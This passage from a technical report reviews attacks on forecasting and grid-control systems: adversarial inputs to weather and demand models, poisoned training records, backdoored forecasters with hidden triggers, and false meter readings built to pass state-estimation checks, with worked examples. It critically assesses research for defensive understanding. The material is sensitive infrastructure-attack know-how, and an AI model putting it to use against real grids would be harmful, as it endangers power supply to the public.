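Convergence also doesn't guarantee the best forecast. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Another model might have smaller errors because it makes behaviour more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the model with the smallest errors are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved.

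### A forecast that an attacker can tip over

A forecast consisting of a single number shows how little an attacker may need to add. Suppose an operator forecasts evening demand in gigawatts, customers react, and the operator uses the resulting demand as the next forecast:

new forecast = 54 − 0.8 × last forecast

A forecast of 30 leads to another forecast of 30. If the operator starts at 31, the next forecasts are 29.2, 30.64 and 29.49. Each error is 0.8 times the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign, so after 21 rounds less than 1% of the initial error remains. If the model minimises squared errors, γ and β are equal, so Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires only that the sensitivity, here 0.8, be below 1.

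Now suppose an attacker controls a tenth of the response and makes it react with a slope of −3 around the same balance of 30 gigawatts. The overall slope becomes

0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × (−3) = −1.02

and the swings grow by 2% a round. The attacker's tenth supplies less than a third of the total reaction. Honest customers supply the rest, and they have not changed their behaviour.

The operator can respond by moving only halfway from the last forecast to each new estimate. The multiplier on the error becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.02), or −0.01, so the error shrinks to 1% of its size in one round.

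| Error in gigawatts | At the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers, full retraining | 1 | −0.8 | 0.11 | less than 0.001 in size |
| Attacker present, full retraining | 1 | −1.02 | 1.22 | −2.00 |
| Attacker present, halfway steps | 1 | −0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

This attack works only because the system was already close to its limit. If honest customers had a slope of −0.4, the same attacker would bring the total to −0.66 and the swings would still die out. The error also grows slowly, taking five weeks to double with one forecast a day, although an attacker with a larger share or a steeper response would need less time.

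This halfway method, called damped retraining, stabilises forecasts for any slope between −3 and 1. The small step size in Tan and colleagues' pricing scheme is the same precaution. Damping does not stabilise a forecast that strongly reinforces itself, as when a predicted fuel shortage sends drivers to fill their tanks. With a slope of 1.2, the error still grows by 10% a round. Damping also slows the response when demand rises for reasons unrelated to the forecast, because the operator picks up only half of the rise in the first round.

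Perdomo and colleagues analysed a form of gradual retraining in which the operator takes one small step towards a lower loss each time. Their guarantee for it requires a lower sensitivity than their guarantee for full retraining. It doesn't prove that small steps can stabilise an unstable loop, because it has to cover responses in both directions and small steps help with only one.

### Memory and outside drift

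In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the population reacts to each model as if it were the first anyone had ever used. Electricity customers do not behave like this. A driver who charged a car last night because of a high predicted price has less reason to charge it tonight, whatever the new forecast is. Researchers have extended the theory to cover such carry-over effects and delayed reactions.

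A delay can weaken a defence that works well without it. In the example above, suppose that customers take a round longer to react, so each new estimate depends on the forecast before last. Halfway steps still defeat the attacker, but each round now leaves on average 71% of the error instead of 1%. The steepest slope at which halfway steps work falls from −3 to −2. Tan and colleagues' delay attack works in the same way, by making a system that responded promptly depend on past values.

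Demand also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the forecast, such as the weather. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, modelled the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside and the rest responds to the model. The condition for retraining to keep up becomes

ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

If the share varies, the condition uses the smallest value of α. The outside share dilutes the feedback, which makes the condition easier to meet. If a fifth of the data in the worked example came from outside, the attacker's −1.02 would shrink to −0.82 and the swings would die out. Roozbehani and colleagues found the same effect for demand that ignores the price.

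However, the stable model now changes over time, and retraining has to keep up with it. Lee and Zrnic's upper bound on the total extra loss grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data works well when the outside world changes slowly and poorly when it changes suddenly and often.

An attacker could exploit either part of the mixture. One who switches devices on a fixed timetable, regardless of the forecast, belongs to the outside share. This attacker can keep the forecast wrong but cannot make a stable loop unstable. An attacker who reacts to each forecast adds to the sensitivity and can destabilise the loop. Coordination alone does not cause this instability. Lee and Zrnic cite earlier work in which a coordinated group with fixed behaviour made retraining converge faster.

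### Sabotage of the retraining data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025, International Conference on Machine Learning) studies deliberate sabotage of a retraining loop. A company has a generative model, which produces images or text. Users choose the outputs they prefer, and the company trains its next model on those choices. A rival company pays some users to choose badly.

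Users' average satisfaction still rises with each round if the paid users' tastes agree on the whole with everyone else's. If their tastes conflict with those of honest users, satisfaction is no longer guaranteed to rise and may oscillate or drift away from its maximum. Wei and Zhang's upper bound also implies that satisfaction must fall in the next round if the contrary choices are numerous enough and differ enough from honest users' tastes.

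They concluded that mixing in real data is not a sufficient defence, though their formula suggests that it limits the damage. For the same degree of conflict between honest and paid users, reducing the curated share of the training data from 90% to 50% cuts the worst case that the bound allows to a fifth.

A demand forecaster learns mainly from meter readings, not from its own output, so the result applies to it only where users' reactions become training data. The aim is also different, because the rival wants a model that people dislike, and oscillation is only a possible by-product.

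### How well the theory fits an attack on infrastructure

Few of these proofs model anyone who wants to destabilise the system. The customers in Roozbehani and colleagues' proof want cheap electricity. Perdomo and colleagues include people who manipulate their own data, but they are loan applicants hoping for approval. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that adversarial attacks fit within the mathematics of performative prediction, although they mean perturbations of a model's input. Tan and colleagues study destabilisation directly, but of prices rather than retraining.

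Theorems that do not model an attacker can still protect against one. Perdomo and colleagues' result holds for every response within the sensitivity limit, hostile or not, so an attacker who cannot raise the sensitivity above γ/β cannot stop retraining from converging. But an operator would normally estimate sensitivity from past behaviour, which may include no attacks. The theorem also requires the same model to produce the same data whenever the operator uses it. Weather and holidays violate this condition, and an attacker can do so deliberately by changing tactics between rounds.

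A simple regression can satisfy the theorem's conditions on the loss function, but neural networks generally do not. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for full retraining allows only half as much sensitivity, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. A forecaster that uses dozens of weather and calendar variables could not collect that much.

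The feedback may also be very weak. Tan and colleagues noted in 2013 that many retail customers paid fixed or time-of-use tariffs, which gave them little reason to respond to market conditions. Where that is still true, the sensitivity of demand to a forecast is close to zero, and an attacker would have to supply nearly all of the destabilising response. But Roozbehani and colleagues expected storage and automatic demand response to make customers more sensitive to prices, which would bring the loop closer to its stability limit even without an attack.

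## Laboratory tests of how far altered data moves a forecast

The proofs treat the strength of each response as a number that must be measured separately. Laboratory tests measure one of these numbers, which is how far a forecast moves when an attacker alters the data behind it. Researchers run the forecasting model by itself, with no grid, market or public to react to the forecast, so their tests can show error but not instability.

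### How an accurate model can still be easy to mislead

Suppose an operator forecasts evening demand from two thermometers a few streets apart. Training has produced the formula

forecast in gigawatts = 30 + 0.5a − 0.4b

where a and b are the two readings, in degrees above the seasonal average. The thermometers almost always agree, so an extra degree of warmth raises both readings and adds 0.1 gigawatts to the forecast. If demand really responds to warmth in this way, the model is accurate. But an attacker who raises the first reading by a degree and lowers the second by a degree adds 0.9 gigawatts.

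A model with two equal weights of 0.05 would be just as accurate, and this attack would not move it at all.

| Change in the readings | Weights 0.5 and −0.4 | Weights 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both up by 1 degree | +0.1 GW | +0.1 GW |
| First up by 1 degree, second down by 1 degree | +0.9 GW | 0 |

The operator can't choose between these models by checking their accuracy on past evenings, because the thermometers agreed on those evenings.

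Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, prove the general rule that, for a linear forecaster, the largest error a change in the input can cause is the size of the change multiplied by the largest singular value of the table of weights. This value is the most that the table can magnify any input, and in the example it is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or about 0.64 gigawatts per degree.

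An attacker's advantage over random error grows with the number of inputs, and global weather models take in millions of values. If a model has 10,000 inputs with a weight of 0.01 each, random errors of 0.01 mostly cancel and typically move the forecast by 0.01. An attacker who chooses the direction of every error moves it by 1, a hundred times as far.

### Invented storms in GenCast

GenCast, a Google weather model, starts from random noise and refines it in 40 steps into a global forecast for 12 hours ahead, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere. It then repeats the process from its own output to forecast further ahead. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested a version with more than 5 million values per state at 65,160 grid points.

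The attacker in this test knows the whole model and can add faint noise to its starting data. The noise must average zero and be no stronger than 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather. The attack succeeds if the median of five forecasts for two days later passes a threshold for extreme weather at a chosen place. The researchers drew 100 places from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and chose times at random from 2022.

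| Target | Average noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second, averaged over 12 hours |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain and snow | below 0.05% | +221 mm in 12 hours |

Within the limit, two older attack methods never reached the threshold for wind or precipitation, so the result depends on a technique designed for this kind of model.

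The attack could also hide real events. In three historical cases, the researchers altered the data two and a half days before the peak. The predicted rain from Cyclone Amphan (2020) disappeared from the target region, and the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer reached land near New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 also disappeared from the forecast, but the altered temperatures were too low, at 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would surely question.

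#### What the 0.1% means

The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", about as many as tampering with a single satellite would change. But the experiment added noise across the whole global grid, and its percentages give the strength of that noise, not the share of values altered. Changing nearly every value slightly requires a different kind of access from fully controlling one measurement in a thousand.

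About 100 satellites feed the European weather centre's system. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an average one should therefore account for more than 1% of the observation error, so a limit of 0.25% looks cautious. Their estimate is a reasonable bound on the total noise one satellite could add, but it doesn't show that false readings from one satellite could produce the exact pattern the attack needs, in every variable and at every grid point.

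#### The checks that the attack skipped

Before feeding readings into a model, weather services apply quality control, which Imgrund and colleagues describe as mostly hand-written rules. The rules test whether a reading is consistent with neighbouring and earlier readings, and whether it is reasonably close to the best estimate. The services then blend the readings with a recent short-range forecast, a step known as data assimilation.

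The experiment began with the finished grid, after both the rule-based checks and the blending. Imgrund and colleagues argue that the rules exist to catch natural faults and would miss such faint changes, and they calculate that even an idealised statistical test would flag only about 3% of the attacks. An undetected attack might still fail if blending smeared the pattern or averaged it away, which the experiment did not test.

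Services issue new forecasts continually, so an attacker would also have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on it. The researchers suggest that this could even help the attacker, because assimilation carries past errors forward, but they leave the question to later work.

### Other attacks on weather models

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar attack on FourCastNet, a model that NVIDIA released, which uses 20 weather variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. The attacker again knows the whole model, and tries to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours.

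The researchers first allowed any change to the starting data, then changes to surface temperature only, and finally temperature changes within a patch over South America. They also penalised abrupt jumps and unrealistic values. They judged success by how close the forecast came to the false target, which they show on maps without an overall error figure. The temperature-only attack came close to the target. The regional attack changed the forecast over South America but failed to reproduce the intended temperatures, perhaps because the model mixes information between neighbouring places.

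FourCastNet withstands random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so Arif and colleagues compare their attacks with that noise. The total size of the regional attack is 0.105 times that of the noise, and the total size of the temperature-only attack is 0.565 times. Arif and colleagues call both attacks smaller than random noise, but the noise covers all 20 variables everywhere, while the regional attack alters about 0.3% of the values. Per altered value, the regional attack is about twice as strong as the noise, and the temperature-only attack about two and a half times as strong. Because the changes are concentrated, a check on surface temperature alone might detect them more easily than their total size suggests.

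In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) examined what makes such changes conspicuous. They argue that a good forgery must move the forecast only at the chosen place, stay close to the true input, and preserve the natural resemblance between neighbouring places and successive days. Existing methods struggled to do all three. One produced a false forecast of heavy rain over Iowa but left visible marks on the input far from the target. Their own method hides larger changes in the fine detail of the data and achieves the intended forecast about as well as the older methods. It, too, requires full knowledge of the model.

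### Forecasts of demand, traffic and other series

Electricity demand forecasts use weather forecasts as inputs. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) moved demand forecasts up or down by altering only the temperatures from online weather services. Their attacker did not know the forecasting model. A companion study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), explains that this route matters because operators can keep a model private but still take weather data from outside.

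#### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from records in many fields and then forecasts a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them on eight public datasets, including electricity, solar power and road traffic. In one setting the attacker could inspect the model's internal workings. In another, the attacker could only submit inputs and see the forecasts. The success measure is the rise in error relative to the error before the attack. On electricity data, averaged over several attack strengths, the results were:

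| Model | Rise in error with access to the model | Rise in error with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2,725% | 145% |
| TimeMoE | 19% | 37% |
| Moirai | 31% | 6% |
| UniTS | 18% | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 53% |
| Chronos | not tested | 5% |

The paper's headline finding that errors can rise about fiftyfold comes from TimesFM on solar data. Results for the other models vary too much to apply that figure to foundation models in general. The low figures also don't prove that a model is safe. TimeMoE did worse against the attacker with less access, but an attacker with full access could use the same queries, so the full-access result can't be the true worst case. The method that exploits internal access evidently missed input changes that do more damage to TimeMoE's forecasts.

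The permitted change is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues set the limit by multiplying an attack strength of 0.25 to 1 by the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the scale of the data. For a series with a standard deviation of 10, a strength of 0.25 allows any altered reading to change by 25, or two and a half standard deviations. For a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, it allows a change of only 0.0025. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the perturbations are subtle, although the paper describes them that way.

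The study also found that altering the most recent readings usually moved the forecast most. Using a longer history improved ordinary forecasts but made attacks more damaging. When the attacker could alter half the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold.

#### State-space forecasters

A state-space forecaster keeps a compact summary of the past and updates it with each new reading. Anand and Pappas trained one on a single customer's hourly electricity use, and its forecasts were off by 6.5% on average. They then allowed any attack that did not set off an alarm. Even after they retrained the model on attacked examples, its average error rose from 46 kilowatts to 225 under one type of alarm and to 108 under another.

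Spread evenly over the 84 hourly readings that the model takes in, the change permitted in the stronger attack would alter each reading by about 69 kilowatts, more than the model's ordinary error. The effect varied between datasets. The original model's errors rose nearly sixfold on San Francisco traffic but by only 0.3% on daily births in the United States.

Anand and Pappas also built an attack that needs no access to the model, and it raised the error on the births data from 379 to 922. However, their formula uses the alarm's threshold and the size of the true future values, both of which a real attacker would have to guess.

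The instability in their theory is in the forecasting software and can occur even when the grid is steady. If the update rule for the software's internal summary is unstable, an old disturbance can grow with every new reading, and the bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the history.

#### Choosing the moment

In *INTARG*, Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker does better by choosing when to attack. They targeted a model that forecasts household electricity use, attacking in fewer than 10% of time steps, and report that this increased error by up to 2.42 times compared with an attack that ignores timing.

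Part of the difference may come from when the error is measured rather than from the attack itself. The paper's selective method attacks when the model's predicted range is unusually wide, and measures error only at those moments, when forecasts are probably poor anyway. The paper describes a wide range as high confidence, though it normally means low confidence. The paper's figures are consistent with this explanation. With the simplest attack on one dataset, tripling the permitted change raised the error by 17% for the selective method but doubled it for the rival method.

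### Classifiers that judge whether a grid is stable

Some proposed control-room software uses grid measurements to classify the grid as stable or unstable. Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues (2024), in *GAN-GRID*, trained such classifiers on public data from a simulated network with four connection points. The inputs include how quickly participants react and how strongly they respond to price, which also determine stability in the proofs about electricity pricing.

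The best classifier, a neural network, was right 99.9% of the time. Attacks with full access to the model cut this to about 38%, worse than a coin toss. A second classifier, built from decision trees, fell from 99.4% to 3.8% when the attacker tried random changes and kept those that caused mistakes. Attack strengths ran up to 0.5 on normalised inputs, which may be far more than a sensor fault could explain.

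Efatinasab and colleagues put more weight on another test, in which a program with access only to the classifier's answers was trained to generate false records. The classifiers classified 99% of these records as stable. But the records did not have to match the condition of any real grid, and their values differed visibly from genuine ones. To hide an emergency, an attacker would need false readings that also agree with everything else the operator can see. Even then, a false verdict of "stable" could delay a response to instability but would not make the physical grid unstable.

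### Poisoned demand histories

The attacks described so far alter the inputs to a trained model. Data poisoning instead corrupts the records used to train the model, so its forecasts can be wrong even when every live reading is accurate.

In the usual test, researchers pick a random k% of past demand values and raise or lower them by p%. If an attacker raises 20% of the records by 50%, average recorded demand rises by 10%, and an ordinary regression trained on those records will forecast about 33,000 megawatts for a grid with a true demand of 30,000. The operator would then waste money on unneeded capacity. Lowering the records is more dangerous, because the operator may prepare too little supply. If the attacker cuts 10% of the records by 20%, the forecast falls by 2%, or 600 megawatts, which a reserve of 1,500 would cover. Cutting 20% of the records by half would leave a shortfall of 3,000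 megawatts, twice the reserve, if the operator relied only on the forecast.

Luo, Hong and Fang set an early benchmark in 2018 with *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks*. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, they found that widely used models stopped giving reliable forecasts under large data integrity attacks. However, an operator who plots the data may well notice a large attack, such as one that raises a fifth of the records by half.

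Later work made the tampering less obvious. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of the threat to power grids, describes experiments by Liang and colleagues in which altering demand records, temperature records, or both misled forecasts even with detectors in place. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) still applies the simple test to a standard regression model for demand, and offers a regression method that gives less weight to suspicious records.

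Federated learning, which keeps customers' data private, gives saboteurs another way to distort forecasts. Each participant trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, so a saboteur can send false changes without tampering with anyone else's data. Deng and colleagues report that Chichifoi and others tested this on temperature forecasting and found that a small group of corrupted participants could distort predictions over large regions.

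### From the laboratory to a working service

Full access to the model is a fair assumption for GenCast and FourCastNet, because their developers published them, but less so for a grid operator's private demand model. Without access, an attacker normally learns by trial and error, which would be slow with weather forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that a service producing one forecast every 12 hours would need about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries. An attacker could instead build a copy of the model from published forecasts, but this would also take a long time.

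Public datasets make the experiments easy to repeat, but they differ from what operators use. The GenCast and FourCastNet studies rely on ERA5, a historical record that has already been through assimilation. The household data come from single homes, where one kettle visibly changes demand, while a grid operator forecasts the combined demand of millions.

Zhang and colleagues warn that small perturbations could lead to "cascading failures", but their experiments end with the forecast. The self-influencing forecast from the previous section shows how much is missing. There, each new forecast was 54 minus 0.8 times the last. If an attacker uses the two thermometers to add 0.9 gigawatts every round, the rule becomes

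new forecast = 54.9 − 0.8 × last forecast

The forecast settles at 30.5 instead of 30, and any disturbance still shrinks by a fifth each round. The error is permanent, but the loop is as stable as before. To destabilise it, the attacker would have to make the false readings depend on the last forecast, for example by subtracting 0.3 gigawatts for every gigawatt that forecast was above 30. The slope would then be −1.1, and the swings would grow by 10% a round. A very sensitive model would let an attacker do this with smaller changes to the readings, but none of these experiments included the loop needed to test this.

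## Simulations of grid operation on false data

Several research groups have simulated a grid in which an operator acts on false data and the grid then has to meet the true demand. The laboratory tests did not include this step. Most of these simulations end in higher costs or a shortage of power. Only one group reports instability, in a simulation of a very small grid.

### Two decisions, a day apart

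An operator first uses the demand forecast to decide which generators to start for the next day, a step called unit commitment. Large power stations can take hours to start, so a generator left out of the plan may not be available if demand turns out to be high. The operator then divides the actual demand among the running generators in real time at the lowest cost, a step called economic dispatch.

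Suppose true demand at midday tomorrow will be 8,000 megawatts, and an attacker has lowered the forecast to 7,500. The operator adds a reserve of 3% of the forecast, or 225 megawatts, and starts generators that can supply 7,725. At midday supply is 275 megawatts short, and the operator has to shed that much load unless it can find power elsewhere.

| Forecast (MW) | 3% reserve | Ready | Against true demand of 8,000 |
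|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 240 | 8,240 | 240 to spare |
| 7,800 | 234 | 8,034 | 34 to spare |
| 7,500 | 225 | 7,725 | 275 short |
| 8,500 | 255 | 8,755 | 755 to spare, at extra cost |

Under this rule, the reserve covers a forecast that is up to 2.9% too low. Luck also matters, because generators add capacity in large blocks. Customers notice nothing if the cheapest set of generators that covers 7,725 megawatts happens to total 8,100.

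A forecast with the right peak but the wrong shape can also leave the grid short. Suppose the running generators can together raise their output by 400 megawatts an hour, and the forecast shows a morning rise of 300. If demand rises by 700 instead, the grid is 300 megawatts short for that hour, even though the generators have capacity to spare.

### Swiss demand on a test grid

Chen and Tan simulated both decisions using hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017, which normally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. Their forecasting model had an average error of 1.58%. Altering the temperature inputs by at most 1°F (about half a degree Celsius) moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, and altering them by up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200. With a 4°F limit, the average error rose to 11.7% if the attacker could query the model and to 9.8% if the attacker instead trained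 a copy on the same historical data.

The simulated grid had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and no power lines. When the attacker lowered forecasts by changing temperatures by up to 4°F, the operator had to shed load on 19 or 22 of the 70 simulated days, depending on the attack method. Demand also rose faster than the generators could follow on at least 60 of the 70 days, but the paper gives no count for unaltered forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these days were due to the attack. When the attacker raised forecasts instead, the extra cost on some days equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation, about a fifth of a day's bill.

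The group's fuller study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added power lines to the simulation. It spread the Swiss demand over a standard test network with 14 connection points and simulated 122 days. The generators could supply more than 1.5 times the year's peak demand, so any shortage arose because plants were not running or their power could not reach customers. The operator never shed load when the forecasts were unaltered. With changes of up to 5°F, an attacker who knew the network's layout and chose which local forecasts to alter caused load shedding on more than 100 of the 122 days. Altering a single local forecast was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the layout and chose forecasts at random did less damage with the same number of altered forecasts, but still caused load shedding.

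The study also used a network with 118 connection points, where altering five or ten local forecasts led to overloaded lines and load shedding. This example covered one day, so it does not show how often the attack would work.

#### How much the thin reserve explains

These results depend heavily on the 3% reserve. The seven generators have a combined capacity of 11,900 megawatts, an average of 1,700 each. An operator needs at least 1,700 megawatts in reserve to keep the grid running after the sudden loss of the largest one, and that reserve would also cover a forecast error of 1,200 megawatts. Chen and Tan's operator holds about 240 megawatts at a demand of 8,000, and could easily have had to shed load after an ordinary breakdown.

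The simulated operator also fixes the list of generators a day ahead and never revisits it. A real control room keeps comparing demand with the plan, as NESO's energy team does over the last four hours. If the false forecast in the worked example were 500 megawatts too low all morning, the error would be obvious well before midday, and starting one 300-megawatt generator would close the gap. The attacker could prevent this correction only by also falsifying the later forecasts or the meter readings that expose the error.

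The simulated grid also concentrates a whole country's demand at no more than 14 points, so each local forecast covers more than 570 megawatts on average. The operator cannot import power from neighbours. The figure of 100 days in 122 is therefore good evidence that small changes to weather data can leave a grid with a thin reserve short of power, but it is a poor estimate of how often this would happen on a real grid.

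Neither simulation feeds the shortage back into the next forecast. In this report's terms, they show a wrong forecast leading to an unavailable service, but not instability.

### Restarting a network after a blackout

A grid has the least margin for error just after a blackout. Operators restore a local network in stages, reconnecting some customers at each stage, and they need forecasts because they can't meter the demand of customers who are still disconnected. Demand also returns above its normal level, partly because heaters and fridges that usually run at different times all start together.

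Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, represent this surge by the formula

demand = normal demand × (1 + a·e^(−t/τ))

where t is the time since reconnection. For homes reconnected in the morning they set a to 1.33 and τ to 11.5 minutes, so demand starts at 2.33 times normal and is still about 1.5 times normal after 11.5 minutes.

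The simulated local network had 123 connection points, and faults had split it into four microgrids, small grids that run by themselves. Some of the power sources in each microgrid produce the output that the operator sets. The others have to absorb any mismatch between supply and demand, and after the first stage the model limits how much they can change their output. The attacker alters a few weather inputs, which distorts the demand forecasts for seven connection points.

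| Microgrid | Result | Demand above forecast at the failed stage | Demand left unrestored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully restored | no failure | none |
| 2 | Fails at stage 3 | 9 kW in 3,013 (0.3%) | 22% |
| 3 | Fails at stage 3 | 6 kW in 1,475 (0.4%) | 1% |
| 4 | Fails at stage 2 | 22 kW in 2,844 (0.8%) | 81% |

(The demand errors come from one attack setting applied to all four microgrids. The unrestored shares come from the smallest attack that made each microgrid fail.)

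The errors in the third column are very small. Six kilowatts is the power used by two or three kettles. The fourth microgrid withstood an error of 21 kilowatts in its first stage, when the model did not yet limit changes in output, but later failed with an error of almost the same size.

Chao and colleagues assume that the forecasts are accurate apart from the attack. But the Swiss model was off by 1.58% for an entire country, and the demand of a few streets is harder to predict. A restoration plan that fails on an error of 0.3% would probably fail without an attacker, so the simulation mainly shows that the plan leaves too little margin for error. Failure here means that the software found no way to carry out the stage as planned within every limit. A crew on site could presumably reconnect slightly fewer customers and carry on.

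### Forecasting models with a hidden trigger

A backdoored model contains dormant sabotage of the kind Thapa and colleagues describe. When a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its recent inputs, the model produces a forecast that the attacker chose in advance.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different group from Chen and Tan, tested such models in *Mind the Intention* on four simulated local networks with 13 to 123 connection points. The models forecast local resources such as solar power, and software used the forecasts to plan each network's operation. The researchers measured how much worse the results were than with perfect foresight, averaged over the four networks.

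| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model, triggered | Voltage violations, clean and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% worse | 87.3% worse | 0.12% and 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% worse | 18.5% worse | 0.07% and 0.28% |
| Both, plus electric-car charging | 3.1% worse | 27.8% worse | 0.14% and 0.48% |

The 87.3% figure for voltage control refers to a score that combines energy losses with a penalty for bad voltages, so it does not measure a rise in the electricity bill. On average, voltages strayed more than 5% from their normal level in less than 1% of cases, so the attack mainly affected costs.

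In one example, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand and the network had to buy electricity at peak prices. If the operator could reduce car charging in real time, the error raised costs and interrupted charging. If not, the planning software found no workable schedule. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe security failure, but the lack of a workable schedule does not show whether any equipment would fail, or which.

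One simulated attack caused more operational damage than an earlier backdoor method, although it changed the forecast less, because it targeted the hours when a wrong forecast most disrupted the schedule. Forecast error is therefore an unreliable measure of harm. An attack that looks weak in a laboratory test may be damaging in operation, and the reverse is also possible.

The backdoor was hard to notice. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average error was 4 to 6% higher than the clean model's on three of the networks and 16% higher on the smallest. Two anomaly detectors did barely better than guessing.

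The paper states that the attacker has no access to the model's design or training. But its method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, which fits a supplier selling a tampered model better than an outsider inserting false records into a utility's archive. The simulations don't show how easily an outsider could achieve the same result.

Other researchers have studied attacks on forecasts of wind power and of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency. According to *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), attacks on price forecasts remain "rather unexplored". This gap matters because prices are one of the main ways a forecast can change demand and close a feedback loop.

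### False readings that agree with one another

A control room can catch a false forecast by comparing it with current measurements, so an attacker may want to falsify those too. The control room's software calculates the condition of the grid that best fits all the meter readings, a process called state estimation. It then compares each reading with the value that this estimate implies. If the differences, called residuals, are too large taken together, the software reports bad data.

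Suppose two equally reliable meters measure the same line, which carries 100 megawatts. The best estimate is the average of their readings. The software takes the square root of the sum of the two squared residuals and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 3 megawatts.

| Readings (MW) | Estimate | Combined residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| 110 and 100 | 105 | 7.1 | Alarm |
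| 110 and 110 | 110 | 0 | Passes |

Raising one meter's reading by 10 megawatts sets off the alarm, but raising both readings by that amount doesn't, and the operator then believes the flow is 10 megawatts higher than it is.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size in a simplified linear model. The readings z depend on the state x through

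z = Hx + e

where H is a table of what each meter should read in each state and e is ordinary measurement error. Let x̂ be the software's estimate of x. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The residual is then

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before the attack. If the true readings pass the check, so do the false ones, however large c is. In the example, H is a column of two ones and c is 10.

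An attacker can succeed by controlling a small fraction of the meters. In a simulated network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to change only 10 readings to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the grid is connected at the time. Suppose two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts into a town, and a third meter reads the total of 100. Adding 10 to the readings for the first line and the total gives 70, 40 and 110, which are consistent. If engineers have moved the first line to another substation for maintenance, the third meter reads only the 40 from the second line. The same change now gives 40 on the second line's meter and 50 on the third, and the mismatch shows up in the residual.

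In a longer journal version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledged several obstacles to such an attack. Maintenance and unexpected outages often change the grid's configuration, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded places. Experienced operators may notice anomalies that the software doesn't detect, and the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids. The proof shows that a consistency check can't guarantee that the data are genuine. How a wrong estimate affects the grid depends on how operators use the estimate.

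### Random and informed attacks on stability

In *False Data Injection Attack Against Power System Small-Signal Stability* (2021), Jafari, Rahman and Paudyal asked whether false readings could lead an operator to choose generator settings that make the grid unstable. They applied the eigenvalue test to a grid that was stable before the attack and had nine connection points, three generators and three large loads.

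In the first test, only one of 7,500 random changes to the load readings made the grid unstable, a success rate of about 0.013%, and it required large changes. The worst eigenvalue in that case, a growth rate, was about 3.3. If the model measures time in seconds, as is usual, a small disturbance would double about every 0.2 seconds.

An attacker who knew the grid's layout, the electrical properties of its lines and the characteristics of its generators could destabilise it with much smaller changes. Such an attacker also succeeded when able to alter the readings of only one or two of the three loads.

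Knowledge of the system seems to matter much more for an attack meant to destabilise the grid than for one meant to cause a shortage. An attacker can cause a shortage just by pushing the forecast down, and Chen and Tan's attacker did so on many days without knowing anything about the generators. Causing instability requires a particular combination of changes, which a random attempt is very unlikely to produce.

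The result for the informed attacker needs some caution. The equations as printed test the stability of a grid carrying the false loads, but the real grid would carry the true loads with its generators at the misleading settings. The equations also omit the residual check, so they don't show that the false readings would pass it. The calculated minimum attack was larger when the attacker could change more readings. This can't be the true minimum, because that attacker could leave the extra meters alone. Jafari and colleagues suggest that their solver stopped at a local minimum. They leave larger grids and more detailed generator models to future work.

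### Grids that must survive any single failure

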